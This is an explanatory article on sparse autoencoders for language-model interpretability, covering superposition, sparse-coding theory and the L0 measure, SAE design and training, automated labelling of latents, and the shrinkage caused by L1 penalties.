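# Sparse autoencoders, interpretable features and the L0 measure of sparsity

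## Background: activations, probes and sparse dictionary learning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those numbers into parts a person can understand. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large dictionary learned during training. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or the mention of a dog. L0 is the number of directions used for a given input. People usually compare SAEs at a stated L0, because an SAE allowed to use more directions can nearly always reconstruct the model's state more closely.

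The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal parts to explain what it computes. Most of the mathematics is older than language models and comes from signal processing and the study of vision.

### Activations and neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's working state for a token is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long, called the activation vector, or activation for short. Geometrically, it is an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

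Reading an activation one number at a time can make sense in layers that apply a non-linear function to each number separately, which gives the individual numbers a special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for these numbers. No single number is special in the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, because an engineer could multiply it by an invertible matrix, reverse the change in the weights that follow, and leave the model's behavior exactly the same.

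Even proper neurons are hard to interpret. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but Elhage and colleagues found that this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The same neuron might fire on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew, so an observer learns little from knowing that it is active. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how models represent these things instead.

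### Concepts as directions

The first is the linear representation hypothesis. On this view the unit of meaning is a direction in activation space, which may run across thousands of neurons at once, and the activation is a weighted sum of such directions:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each w is the direction for one concept, and each f is a number for how strongly that concept is present (zero if it is absent). Only the step from concepts to activation has to be linear. The model can use any amount of non-linear computation to determine each f, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic.

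The best-known evidence that networks represent concepts as directions comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction. Elhage and colleagues add an argument based on how networks compute. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored along a direction in a single step, by weighting its inputs to match that direction. A concept stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to retrieve.

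Concepts in this field are usually called "features", but it isn't entirely clear what counts as one. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so "cat plus car" qualifies as well as "cat" does, which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans can understand, which excludes anything a model has learned that people have not yet discovered, such as an unnamed chemical structure that a protein-folding model might rely on. The third, which they loosely adopted while conceding that it is slightly circular, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The lack of a precise definition matters because asking whether an SAE has found "the model's own features" assumes that a definite list of them exists.

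Not every concept seems to be a single direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the representations of days, months and years, which lie on circles in two-dimensional planes inside the model. Patching those planes changed the model's answers on two test tasks, so the model does use them. Others have pointed out that a circle could also arise from several correlated one-dimensional features squeezed together, and the question is unresolved. In either case, a dictionary of single directions can only cover a curve piece by piece.

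### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents far more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores them along directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. When one concept is active, a reading along any overlapping direction picks up a faint false signal, called interference.

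The scheme helps when concepts are sparse, meaning absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues showed this with a toy network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

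We can work through an even smaller case from Shi and colleagues by hand. Take two features, each equal to 1 with a small probability p and otherwise 0, and store both in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that the first feature is on, a negative h means that the second is on, and zero means that neither is. This reading is wrong only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability p² if they are independent. For p = 0.01, that is one input in ten thousand, and the reading accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. It works only because it treats positive and negative values differently. The best linear reading of h accounts for half the variance, however rare the features are.

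In superposition, some combinations of active features cannot be recovered from the activation. Suppose three features are represented by arrows of equal length in a plane, at 120° to one another. If only one is on, a simple non-linear rule recovers it exactly. If all three are on equally, their arrows sum to zero, and the activation is the same as when no feature is on. How well superposition works therefore depends on which features tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) observes that superposition has mostly been studied with sparse, uncorrelated features, but the features of real text are strongly correlated.

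Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated by 45°, every neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with two others, non-linear representations and compositional representations that involve no features at all. Shi and colleagues cite another cause: even in networks with spare capacity, random initialization can leave several features on the same neuron. Settling the question for a trained language model would require finding more recoverable features than there are dimensions, which is much harder than listing polysemantic neurons. In 2026, some interpretability researchers argued that polysemantic neurons have a different cause entirely. Superposition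 has been demonstrated in toy networks, but in large ones it is best regarded as a plausible working assumption.

### Probes and dictionaries

A linear probe is the standard tool for testing whether a model's activations encode a property, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers collect activations from many texts, label each "French" or "not French", and fit a weighted sum of the activation's numbers that is high for French texts and low for the others. The weights form a direction in activation space, and the probe's accuracy on new texts measures how well that direction separates the two groups.

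Sparse dictionary learning is useful when there is no list of concepts to probe for. It trains on unlabelled activations and learns thousands of directions at once, chosen so that a few of them are enough to rebuild any given activation. Because the directions come without labels, a person or another model has to look at examples afterwards to discover that, say, one of them fires on French text. A dictionary can therefore reveal concepts that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot do. However, it may well have no direction for the concept its user cares about, and there is no set of correct answers to score it against.

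A successful probe shows that information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make a broad range of properties linearly readable. They also report experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, in which each model had a neuron that detected French text well. Deleting that neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

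A failed linear probe is also inconclusive. In the one-number example above, a linear reading explains at most half of each feature's variance, but a non-linear reading that distinguishes positive from negative values can recover both features almost perfectly. This is one argument for dictionaries with a non-linear reading step, such as SAEs.

### Three ways to measure a code

A *code* is a list of coefficients, one for each dictionary direction. For example, in a dictionary with four directions, the code (0, 3, 0, −4) means 3 times the second direction minus 4 times the fourth, with none of the first or third. There are three common ways to measure a code's size.

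- The L0 norm counts the non-zero entries. Here it is 2.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, 3 + 4 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the arrow, √(3² + 4²) = √25 = 5.

Unlike L1 and L2, L0 ignores the size of the nonzero entries. Doubling every entry doubles L1 and L2, to 14 and 10, but leaves L0 at 2. A true norm has to scale with its vector, which is why mathematicians tend to put the word in quotation marks when they refer to the L0 "norm". Because L0 ignores size, it is also sensitive to very small values. Changing one of the zeros to 0.001 raises L0 to 3 but barely changes L1 and L2. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) even doubt that L0 is the right notion for empirical work, because real data rarely produce exact zeros. SAEs avoid this problem because their design forces most entries to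 be exactly zero.

### Sparse coding

With these in hand the problem behind SAEs takes one line. Given many activations x, find a dictionary D, a matrix whose m columns are directions of length one, and a code z for each activation, so as to minimise

‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₀

summed over all the activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction Dz. The second charges a price λ for every direction in use. The dictionary is normally overcomplete, meaning that m exceeds the number of dimensions n, and superposition is the reason to want this. Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most n directions, too few to give each concept its own if the model stores more than n of them.

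An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many codes reconstruct the same activation exactly. The sparsity term determines which code is selected. Researchers in signal processing spent years studying whether that code is the right one.

Sparse coding in this form comes from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a sparse code of this kind, learned from photographs of natural scenes, could account for the response properties of simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more elements than dimensions. They found that because the elements overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed for a given image, so the output is no longer a purely linear function of the input. They suggested that this could explain mild non-linearities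 that physiologists had recorded in the same cells.

Engineers then wanted dictionaries for compressing and denoising images. *K-SVD*, by Aharon, Elad and colleagues, introduced a typical method in the 2000s. The method alternates between two easier problems. It holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for every signal, then holds the choice of active directions fixed and improves the directions one at a time. During the 2010s, researchers in natural language processing applied sparse coding to word vectors, where it can split the single vector of an ambiguous word such as "bank" into separate directions for its senses. Researchers next applied it to transformer activations. Since 2023, interpretability researchers have mostly fitted these dictionaries with SAEs, which replace the search for each code with one quick pass through a small network.

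### Why the sparsest code is hard to find

Finding the sparsest code for an activation x is hard even when the dictionary D is known. The simplest approach is to try every set of s directions and check whether any set can rebuild x. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets to try with 200 directions and s = 10, and about 10¹⁴⁶ with 16,384 directions and s = 50, which is a modest setting for an SAE.

Minimizing L0 is NP-hard in general, because a fast method that worked for every dictionary and every x would also give a fast method for the whole class of search problems known as NP. Gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, doesn't work on L0 directly because L0 is flat almost everywhere. Shrinking a coefficient from 3 to 2.9 leaves L0 unchanged, and L0 drops only when the coefficient reaches zero, so the slope doesn't show which coefficients to remove.

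There are two standard ways round this, and a tiny dictionary shows both. Take three directions in the plane: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), and the diagonal between them, d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The target is x = (1, 1). Each of these codes rebuilds it exactly, up to rounding:

| Code (d₁, d₂, d₃) | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 3 | 1.71 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

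The first way is to penalise L1 instead of L0. In the table, the code with the smallest L2 uses all three directions, because squaring penalises one large coefficient more than several small ones. The code with the smallest L1 is also the sparsest. L1 has a definite slope everywhere except at zero, and it is the closest convex penalty to L0 (convex penalties have no false minima to get stuck in). Minimising L1 subject to exact reconstruction is called basis pursuit, and linear programming can solve it.

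In practice one tolerates some error and minimises ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular, one can solve this by computing the overlap of x with each direction, setting to zero every overlap smaller than λ in size, and moving the others towards zero by λ. With λ = 0.5, the overlaps (0.2, 3, −0.1, −4) become (0, 2.5, 0, −3.5). The small entries are now zero, as intended, but the large ones have shrunk too. L1 therefore systematically understates how strongly each direction is present, which L0 would not do.

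The L1 penalty also depends on the length of the dictionary's directions. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, so the directions must have a fixed length.

The second way is greedy. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the code one direction at a time:

1. Start with an empty code. The residual, the part of x still to be explained, is x itself.
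2. Measure the overlap of every dictionary direction with the residual, and add the direction with the largest overlap (in absolute value) to the active set.
3. Recompute the coefficients of all active directions together, by least squares, so that they rebuild x as closely as that set allows.
4. Subtract the reconstruction from x to get the new residual.
5. Stop if the residual is small enough or if the set has reached its allowed size. Otherwise return to step 2.

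For x = (3, 1) and the three directions above, the overlaps are 3, 1 and 2.83. The algorithm picks d₁, which leaves a residual of (0, 1), then picks d₂ and stops with the code (3, 1, 0). Statisticians have used essentially the same procedure, called forward stepwise regression, since at least the 1960s. It is fast, since s rounds need only s sweeps through the dictionary, but it can miss the sparsest code. Bruckstein and colleagues mention explicit constructions in which a code with a few directions exists, but the greedy method makes a bad early choice and uses as many directions as there are dimensions.

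### When the sparsest code is unique

At least three codes rebuild the target (3, 1) exactly. The greedy method returned (3, 1, 0), minimising L1 gives (2, 0, 1.41), and a third is (0, −2, 4.24). Each uses two directions, and no code uses fewer. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ stood for concepts, L0 could not determine which two of them were present.

David Donoho and Michael Elad found a condition that rules this out. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two different directions in the dictionary, that is, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between them. If a code rebuilds x exactly and has fewer than

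(1 + 1/μ) / 2

non-zero entries, then it is the sparsest code for x, and no other code is as sparse.

To prove this, suppose that two different codes rebuild the same x. Their difference gives a combination of dictionary directions that cancels to zero. In that combination, the other directions must offset the one with the largest coefficient. Each overlaps with it by at most μ, so each can offset at most a fraction μ of it. This requires at least 1/μ other directions, or 1 + 1/μ in total. The two codes together must have at least that many non-zero entries, so if one has fewer than half that number, the other has more than half.

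In the small dictionary, the diagonal overlaps with its neighbours by 0.71, so the bound is 1.2. It covers codes that use a single direction, such as the one for (1, 1). It does not cover (3, 1), which has three equally sparse codes.

The bound is too low for a typical SAE, whose L0 runs from the tens into the hundreds. With μ = 0.1, meaning that no two directions in the dictionary are closer than about 84°, the bound is 5.5, so uniqueness is guaranteed for up to 5 active directions. Better spacing would not solve this, because μ has a minimum. For activations with 2,304 numbers and a dictionary of 16,384 directions, the minimum is about 0.019, which would extend the guarantee to 26 active directions. A learned dictionary will be far from that minimum. Since μ is the overlap of the closest pair, two near-duplicates with an overlap of 0.9 reduce the guarantee to one active direction, however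 well spread the others are.

This condition is a worst-case guarantee, and the algorithms typically succeed well beyond it. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gave a single sufficient condition under which both the greedy method and basis pursuit find the sparsest code. It also replaced the worst single overlap with a cumulative measure, which reduces the effect of one highly overlapping pair. Bruckstein and colleagues ran a simulation with 200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The worst overlap was 0.424, so the original condition covered only codes with one active direction. The independence of random directions separately implied that any code with up to 50 active directions was the unique sparsest. Both algorithms recovered the true code reliably for up to 26 active directions, and with a little noise they still did very well up to about 15.

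Past that point the success rate drops suddenly, and the drop is sharper in larger problems. For random directions, L1 minimisation stops working at roughly n / (2 ln(m/n)) active directions when m is much larger than n. For the SAE sizes above, this limit is several hundred, which would be well above the number of active directions in most SAEs. Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao proved a similar result without averaging over codes. If every set of up to 2s directions behaves nearly like a perpendicular set (they called this the restricted isometry property), then L1 minimisation recovers every code with s non-zeros, and its accuracy declines only gradually as noise increases. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability.

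It is debatable how reassuring sparse-recovery guarantees are for a trained model, because its features neither point in random directions nor activate at random. For example, features for French text, French names and accented letters tend to activate together. Shi and colleagues note that applying such a guarantee to a trained network means checking that its directions have the required property. The restricted isometry property is hard to check for 16,384 directions because it concerns every small subset of them.

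A larger problem is that all of these theorems assume the dictionary is known. An SAE has to learn both the dictionary and the codes from activations alone, and a low reconstruction error does not show that it has found the directions the activations were built from. Shi and colleagues review an analysis of the SAE objective in which the optimal solution matches the true features only when those features are extremely sparse. In practice, SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts also learn partly different dictionaries.

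## How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into labelled features

An SAE is a small network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation into a code. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the code, and its weights are the dictionary. Training adjusts both layers together until the output is close to the input. The language model that produced the activations does not change.

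### From activation to code and back

The hidden units between the two layers are the SAE's latents, and each latent has one dictionary direction. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that each one matches a concept in the model. The number of latents is the SAE's width.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simple design that later SAEs mostly modify. For an activation x, one pass has four steps:

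1. Subtract the decoder bias b_d, a learned vector that stands for a typical activation: x̄ = x − b_d.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix and add the encoder bias: p = W_e x̄ + b_e. This gives one number per latent.
3. Apply a nonlinearity. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: z = ReLU(p).
4. Add up the dictionary directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, and put the decoder bias back: x̂ = Dz + b_d.

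Each row of W_e works much like a linear probe, but is trained without labels. The matching entry of b_e sets how large the row's weighted sum must be before the latent fires.

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ S(z) + auxiliary terms

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, as in sparse coding. In the first SAEs, S was the L1 norm; later designs penalise or cap the active latents in other ways. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that ReLU alone would not make the latents sparse enough, because it sets negative values to zero but leaves small positive ones.

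Optional auxiliary terms train parts of the SAE that the rest of the loss doesn't. In a gated SAE, for example, a step function switches each latent on or off, but it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The auxiliary term trains the values fed into the step function by using them to reconstruct the activation without passing through the step.

An L1 penalty only works if training cannot lower it by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by resetting every direction to length one after each training step. They also found a small gain from first removing the part of each update that would only have changed a direction's length. Unit length also gives the values a common scale, so a latent with the value 2.0 adds an arrow of length 2 to the reconstruction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly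 and colleagues (2024) let the lengths vary but multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction inside the penalty, so that lengthening a direction no longer helped.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has three directions of length one, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (1.2, 1.6). This activation is exactly 2.0 times d₃, so the code (0, 0, 2.0) rebuilds it with one latent. The code (1.2, 1.6, 0) also rebuilds it exactly, but uses two latents.

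The simplest encoder uses the dictionary directions themselves as its rows and has no biases. Each latent's value is then the overlap of its direction with x:

- d₁ gives 1.2.
- d₂ gives 1.6.
- d₃ gives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0.

All three are positive, so ReLU removes none of them. The decoder returns 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ + 2.0d₃ = (2.4, 3.2), which is twice the activation. The encoder overshoots because it computes every latent's value from the whole activation, regardless of what the other latents already explain. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by subtracting as it goes: it would pick d₃, find nothing left over, and stop. (Some later SAEs build this kind of subtraction into the encoder.)

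A negative bias can stop the wrong latents from firing, but it also weakens the correct one. With a bias of −1.6 for every latent, the code becomes (0, 0, 0.4), so only the correct latent fires, at a fifth of its proper strength.

Tilting the encoder rows away from the dictionary directions works better. If the row for d₁ is (1, −0.75) and the row for d₂ is (−1.33, 1), both give zero on x, and the code is the correct (0, 0, 2.0). Bricken and colleagues saw this tilt in their trained SAEs. Three latents for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) had similar dictionary directions, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which kept the latents from firing on one another's text.

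Even with the tilt, this encoder's third latent wrongly fires at 0.6 on the activation (1, 0), which is d₁. No other row and bias for that latent would prevent all such errors. For the latent to give the right value for d₃ at two different strengths, its bias must be zero and its row (a, b) must satisfy 0.6a + 0.8b = 1. At least one of a and b is then positive, so the latent also fires on d₁ or d₂.

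### The amortisation gap

An SAE does the heavy computation of sparse coding once, during training, and afterwards computes each code in a single step. Statisticians call this amortised inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised solution to the sparse coding problem. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's code falls short of the best sparse code. The gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

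O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the standard encoder is never flexible enough to recover all the true codes when there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. This holds even where sparse recovery theory guarantees that a better method would recover them.

The proof is by contradiction. If a perfect encoder existed, then when a single feature is on, its own latent would have to receive the correct value before the ReLU, and every other latent would have to receive zero or less. Everything before the ReLU is linear, so when two features are on together, the first feature's latent receives its correct value plus whatever the second feature adds. That addition is zero or negative, and the total must still be correct, so the addition must be zero. The same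 holds for every pair, so each feature affects only its own latent. With N features, the latents would then need N independent inputs, but the encoder computes them all from an activation with fewer than N numbers, so a perfect encoder cannot exist.

The theorem is a worst-case result about recovering every possible code exactly, so it is compatible with earlier theorems showing that a ReLU encoder that starts close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn codes. It doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or several rounds of refinement. Experiments are needed to determine how much the gap matters in practice.

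O'Neill and colleagues first made synthetic activations of 8 numbers from 16 features, three active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and recovered feature strengths. When they trained the encoders to output the true strengths, one with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one, and the difference grew slightly with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. In the realistic case, where each method had to learn both the dictionary and the strengths, the extra layer barely improved the recovered strengths. Sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each activation, scored over 10% higher than the rest.

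They then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 directions on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI. The encoder with the extra layer used slightly fewer latents per token than the standard SAE (31 against 36) and had a slightly lower error. Its latents were also much easier to describe. A language model wrote a short description of each latent, and a second instance used the description to pick out the texts on which the latent fires. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.83 with the extra layer and about 0.6 for the standard SAE.

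But iterative sparse coding also scored only about 0.6, so these results don't show that a more thorough search gives latents that are easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained the iterative method poorly, and they don't explain why the extra layer helps.

Bricken and colleagues also gave a reason to keep the encoder weak. They worried that a powerful search might recover features that the language model itself cannot access, since exact sparse recovery is NP-hard and the model is certainly not doing that. A one-step encoder resembles a layer of the model, so it should have roughly the same power to read features out. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an activation deep in a model is the product of many layers of computation. A one-step encoder suits someone studying what the next layer can readily use, but it may miss information that is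 harder to read out.

### Training data and dead latents

To make training data, researchers run the language model over a large body of text and save its activations at one layer. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled them, so that each training step used activations from many documents. They trained on 8 billion activations without repeating any, and found that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained on only 5 to 50 million activations, which took under an hour on one graphics processor.

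Some latents stop firing during training. If no activation pushes a latent above zero, the ReLU passes no gradient back to revive it. Such latents are called "dead", and they waste part of the dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. At four points in training, they listed the latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. For each one, they picked an activation at random, favouring those the SAE reconstructed worst, and made it the latent's new dictionary direction. The new encoder row pointed the same way but was a fifth as long as the average row, so that the latent would fire weakly at first and not disrupt the others. The method still caused sudden jumps in the loss.

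In their main SAE, 168 of the 4,096 latents were dead at the end of training. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these made sense. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired very rarely. These rare latents had almost identical encoder rows, and he could not work out what their shared direction meant.

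The share of dead latents can be much higher in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead. The largest SAE had only about 12 million working latents. These percentages of dead latents may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tested on 10 million tokens, and a working latent could look dead if what it represents didn't appear in them.

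### How latents get their names

With thousands or millions of latents to label, researchers leave most of the work to language models. The usual method comes from Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who developed it in 2023 to describe single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAEs as follows:

1. Run the SAE on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and find the 20 on which the latent fires most strongly.
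2. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the latent's value at each token, and ask for an explanation of when the latent fires.
3. Give the explanation to a second model, GPT-3.5, and have it predict the latent's value at each token of ten new fragments. Five of these activate the latent strongly and five are random.
4. Use the correlation between the predicted and the actual values as the latent's score.

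The descriptions of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries had mixed scores. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so it did not help predict when the latent fires.

A polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning if its strongest examples are all of one kind. Bricken and colleagues therefore used examples from the whole range of firing strengths, both to write the descriptions and to test them. They also tested the descriptions against the latents' effects. The model was given a description and judged whether the latent or neuron makes a given next token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

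Templeton and colleagues used a rating instead of prediction. They gave Claude 3 Opus a proposed description and texts that activated the latent, and asked it to score the match from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, is harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept. A latent can be specific without being fully sensitive. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that did not fire on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired.

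A good description predicts when a latent fires, but the latent could still reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Researchers check for this by changing the latent's value while the model runs and observing the effect on the output.

### The first studies

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge prompted much of this work with an interim report on using SAEs to take features out of superposition. Two groups then published fuller studies within weeks of each other in 2023.

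Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They compared the description scores of the SAE latents with those of individual residual-stream dimensions, random directions, and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. The latents scored clearly higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had little advantage over any alternative.

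The same study tested whether the latents affect behavior. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version of the sentence with a different name in place of Bob, and copied latent values from that run into the original one. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components to shift the model's answer. But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. Substituting them for the real activations in one layer of the smaller model raised its perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) from 25 to 40.

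Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a transformer with only one layer, where they could trace a latent's effect on the output almost directly. They decomposed its 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096. One member of the team rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score out of 14 was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not even guess what a neuron represented.

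The Arabic latent is the most detailed single example. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron matched it, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Switching the latent off made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing it at a high value made the model generate Arabic script. The researchers chose this latent partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically, so it is cleaner than a typical one.

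When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. With an SAE of 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They acknowledge that both figures probably overstate how well the SAE performs, because the comparison is with a model whose layer outputs nothing.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether the method would work on a large commercial model by applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

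Many of these latents were abstract. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Raising its value made the model report an error in correct code. Lowering it on faulty code made the model give the output that the corrected code would have produced.

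The most active latents did not always have the most influence on the model's output. In one example, the model was told that John wants to be alone and had to predict whether he feels sad or happy. The two latents that contributed most to "sad" were one for wanting solitude and one for sadness. Two of the most active latents responded to the word "alone" and to "be" in phrases like "want to be".

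Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. More common concepts were more likely to have their own latents. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Several broader latents can still identify a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

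### Averaging over a whole turn

All of these SAEs encode one token at a time, which makes long conversations awkward to study. With 50 active latents per token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 latent values to look through, many of them about punctuation or particular words. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) also criticize SAEs for often recovering only token-specific, noisy or very local concepts.

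In a fellowship program at Anthropic, Der, Kamath and Thompson (*Circuits Updates*, June 2026) averaged the activations of all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an SAE on the averages. They kept the architecture and the loss the same. If activations are sums of feature directions, averaging shrinks a feature that is active on one token out of 500 to a five-hundredth of its strength, while a feature that is active throughout keeps its full strength. The average therefore emphasises what the turn as a whole is about.

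*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compares per-token and turn-averaged SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, using a public collection of conversations. The data gave 266 million activations for the per-token SAE but only about 1.58 million turn averages. In one test conversation, the assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

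Der and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the latents. It chose the turn-averaged ones as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. It correctly identified a turn among ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time using per-token ones, which often name exact words from the text. Turn-averaged latents therefore seem better for describing a conversation, and per-token latents for locating where in the text something happens. Der and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and both results rest on the judgment of a single language model.

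## How the limit on active features is imposed

A ReLU encoder leaves many latents slightly above zero, so an SAE needs another way to keep most of them off. The designer can add a penalty on activity to the training loss, in which case L0 is a result of training, or can fix the number of active latents and train the SAE to reconstruct as well as it can with that many. The first SAEs used an L1 penalty, and most later designs began as attempts to fix the problems it causes.

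### The L1 penalty

The researcher chooses λ, the weight of the L1 penalty in the loss. A higher λ gives a lower L0, but the researcher can't know how low until the SAE has trained. To get an L0 of 50, the researcher has to train several SAEs with different values of λ and keep the one whose L0 is closest to 50.

The penalty also makes the active latents too weak. Suppose that a single latent is enough to rebuild an activation, that its direction has length one, and that its right value is 2. If the encoder gives it the value a, the loss is

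(2 − a)² + λa

The loss (2 − a)² + λa has slope −2(2 − a) + λ, which is zero at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the loss is therefore lowest at a = 1.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. At the correct value of 2 the loss is 0.80, so training pushes a below its correct value, an effect called shrinkage.

As in sparse coding with an L1 penalty, every latent shrinks by the same amount, here 0.2, so weak latents lose a larger share of their strength. A latent that should be at 2 loses a tenth, while one that should be at 0.4 loses half. The feature's frequency doesn't affect the shrinkage in this simple case, because it multiplies both terms of the loss equally.

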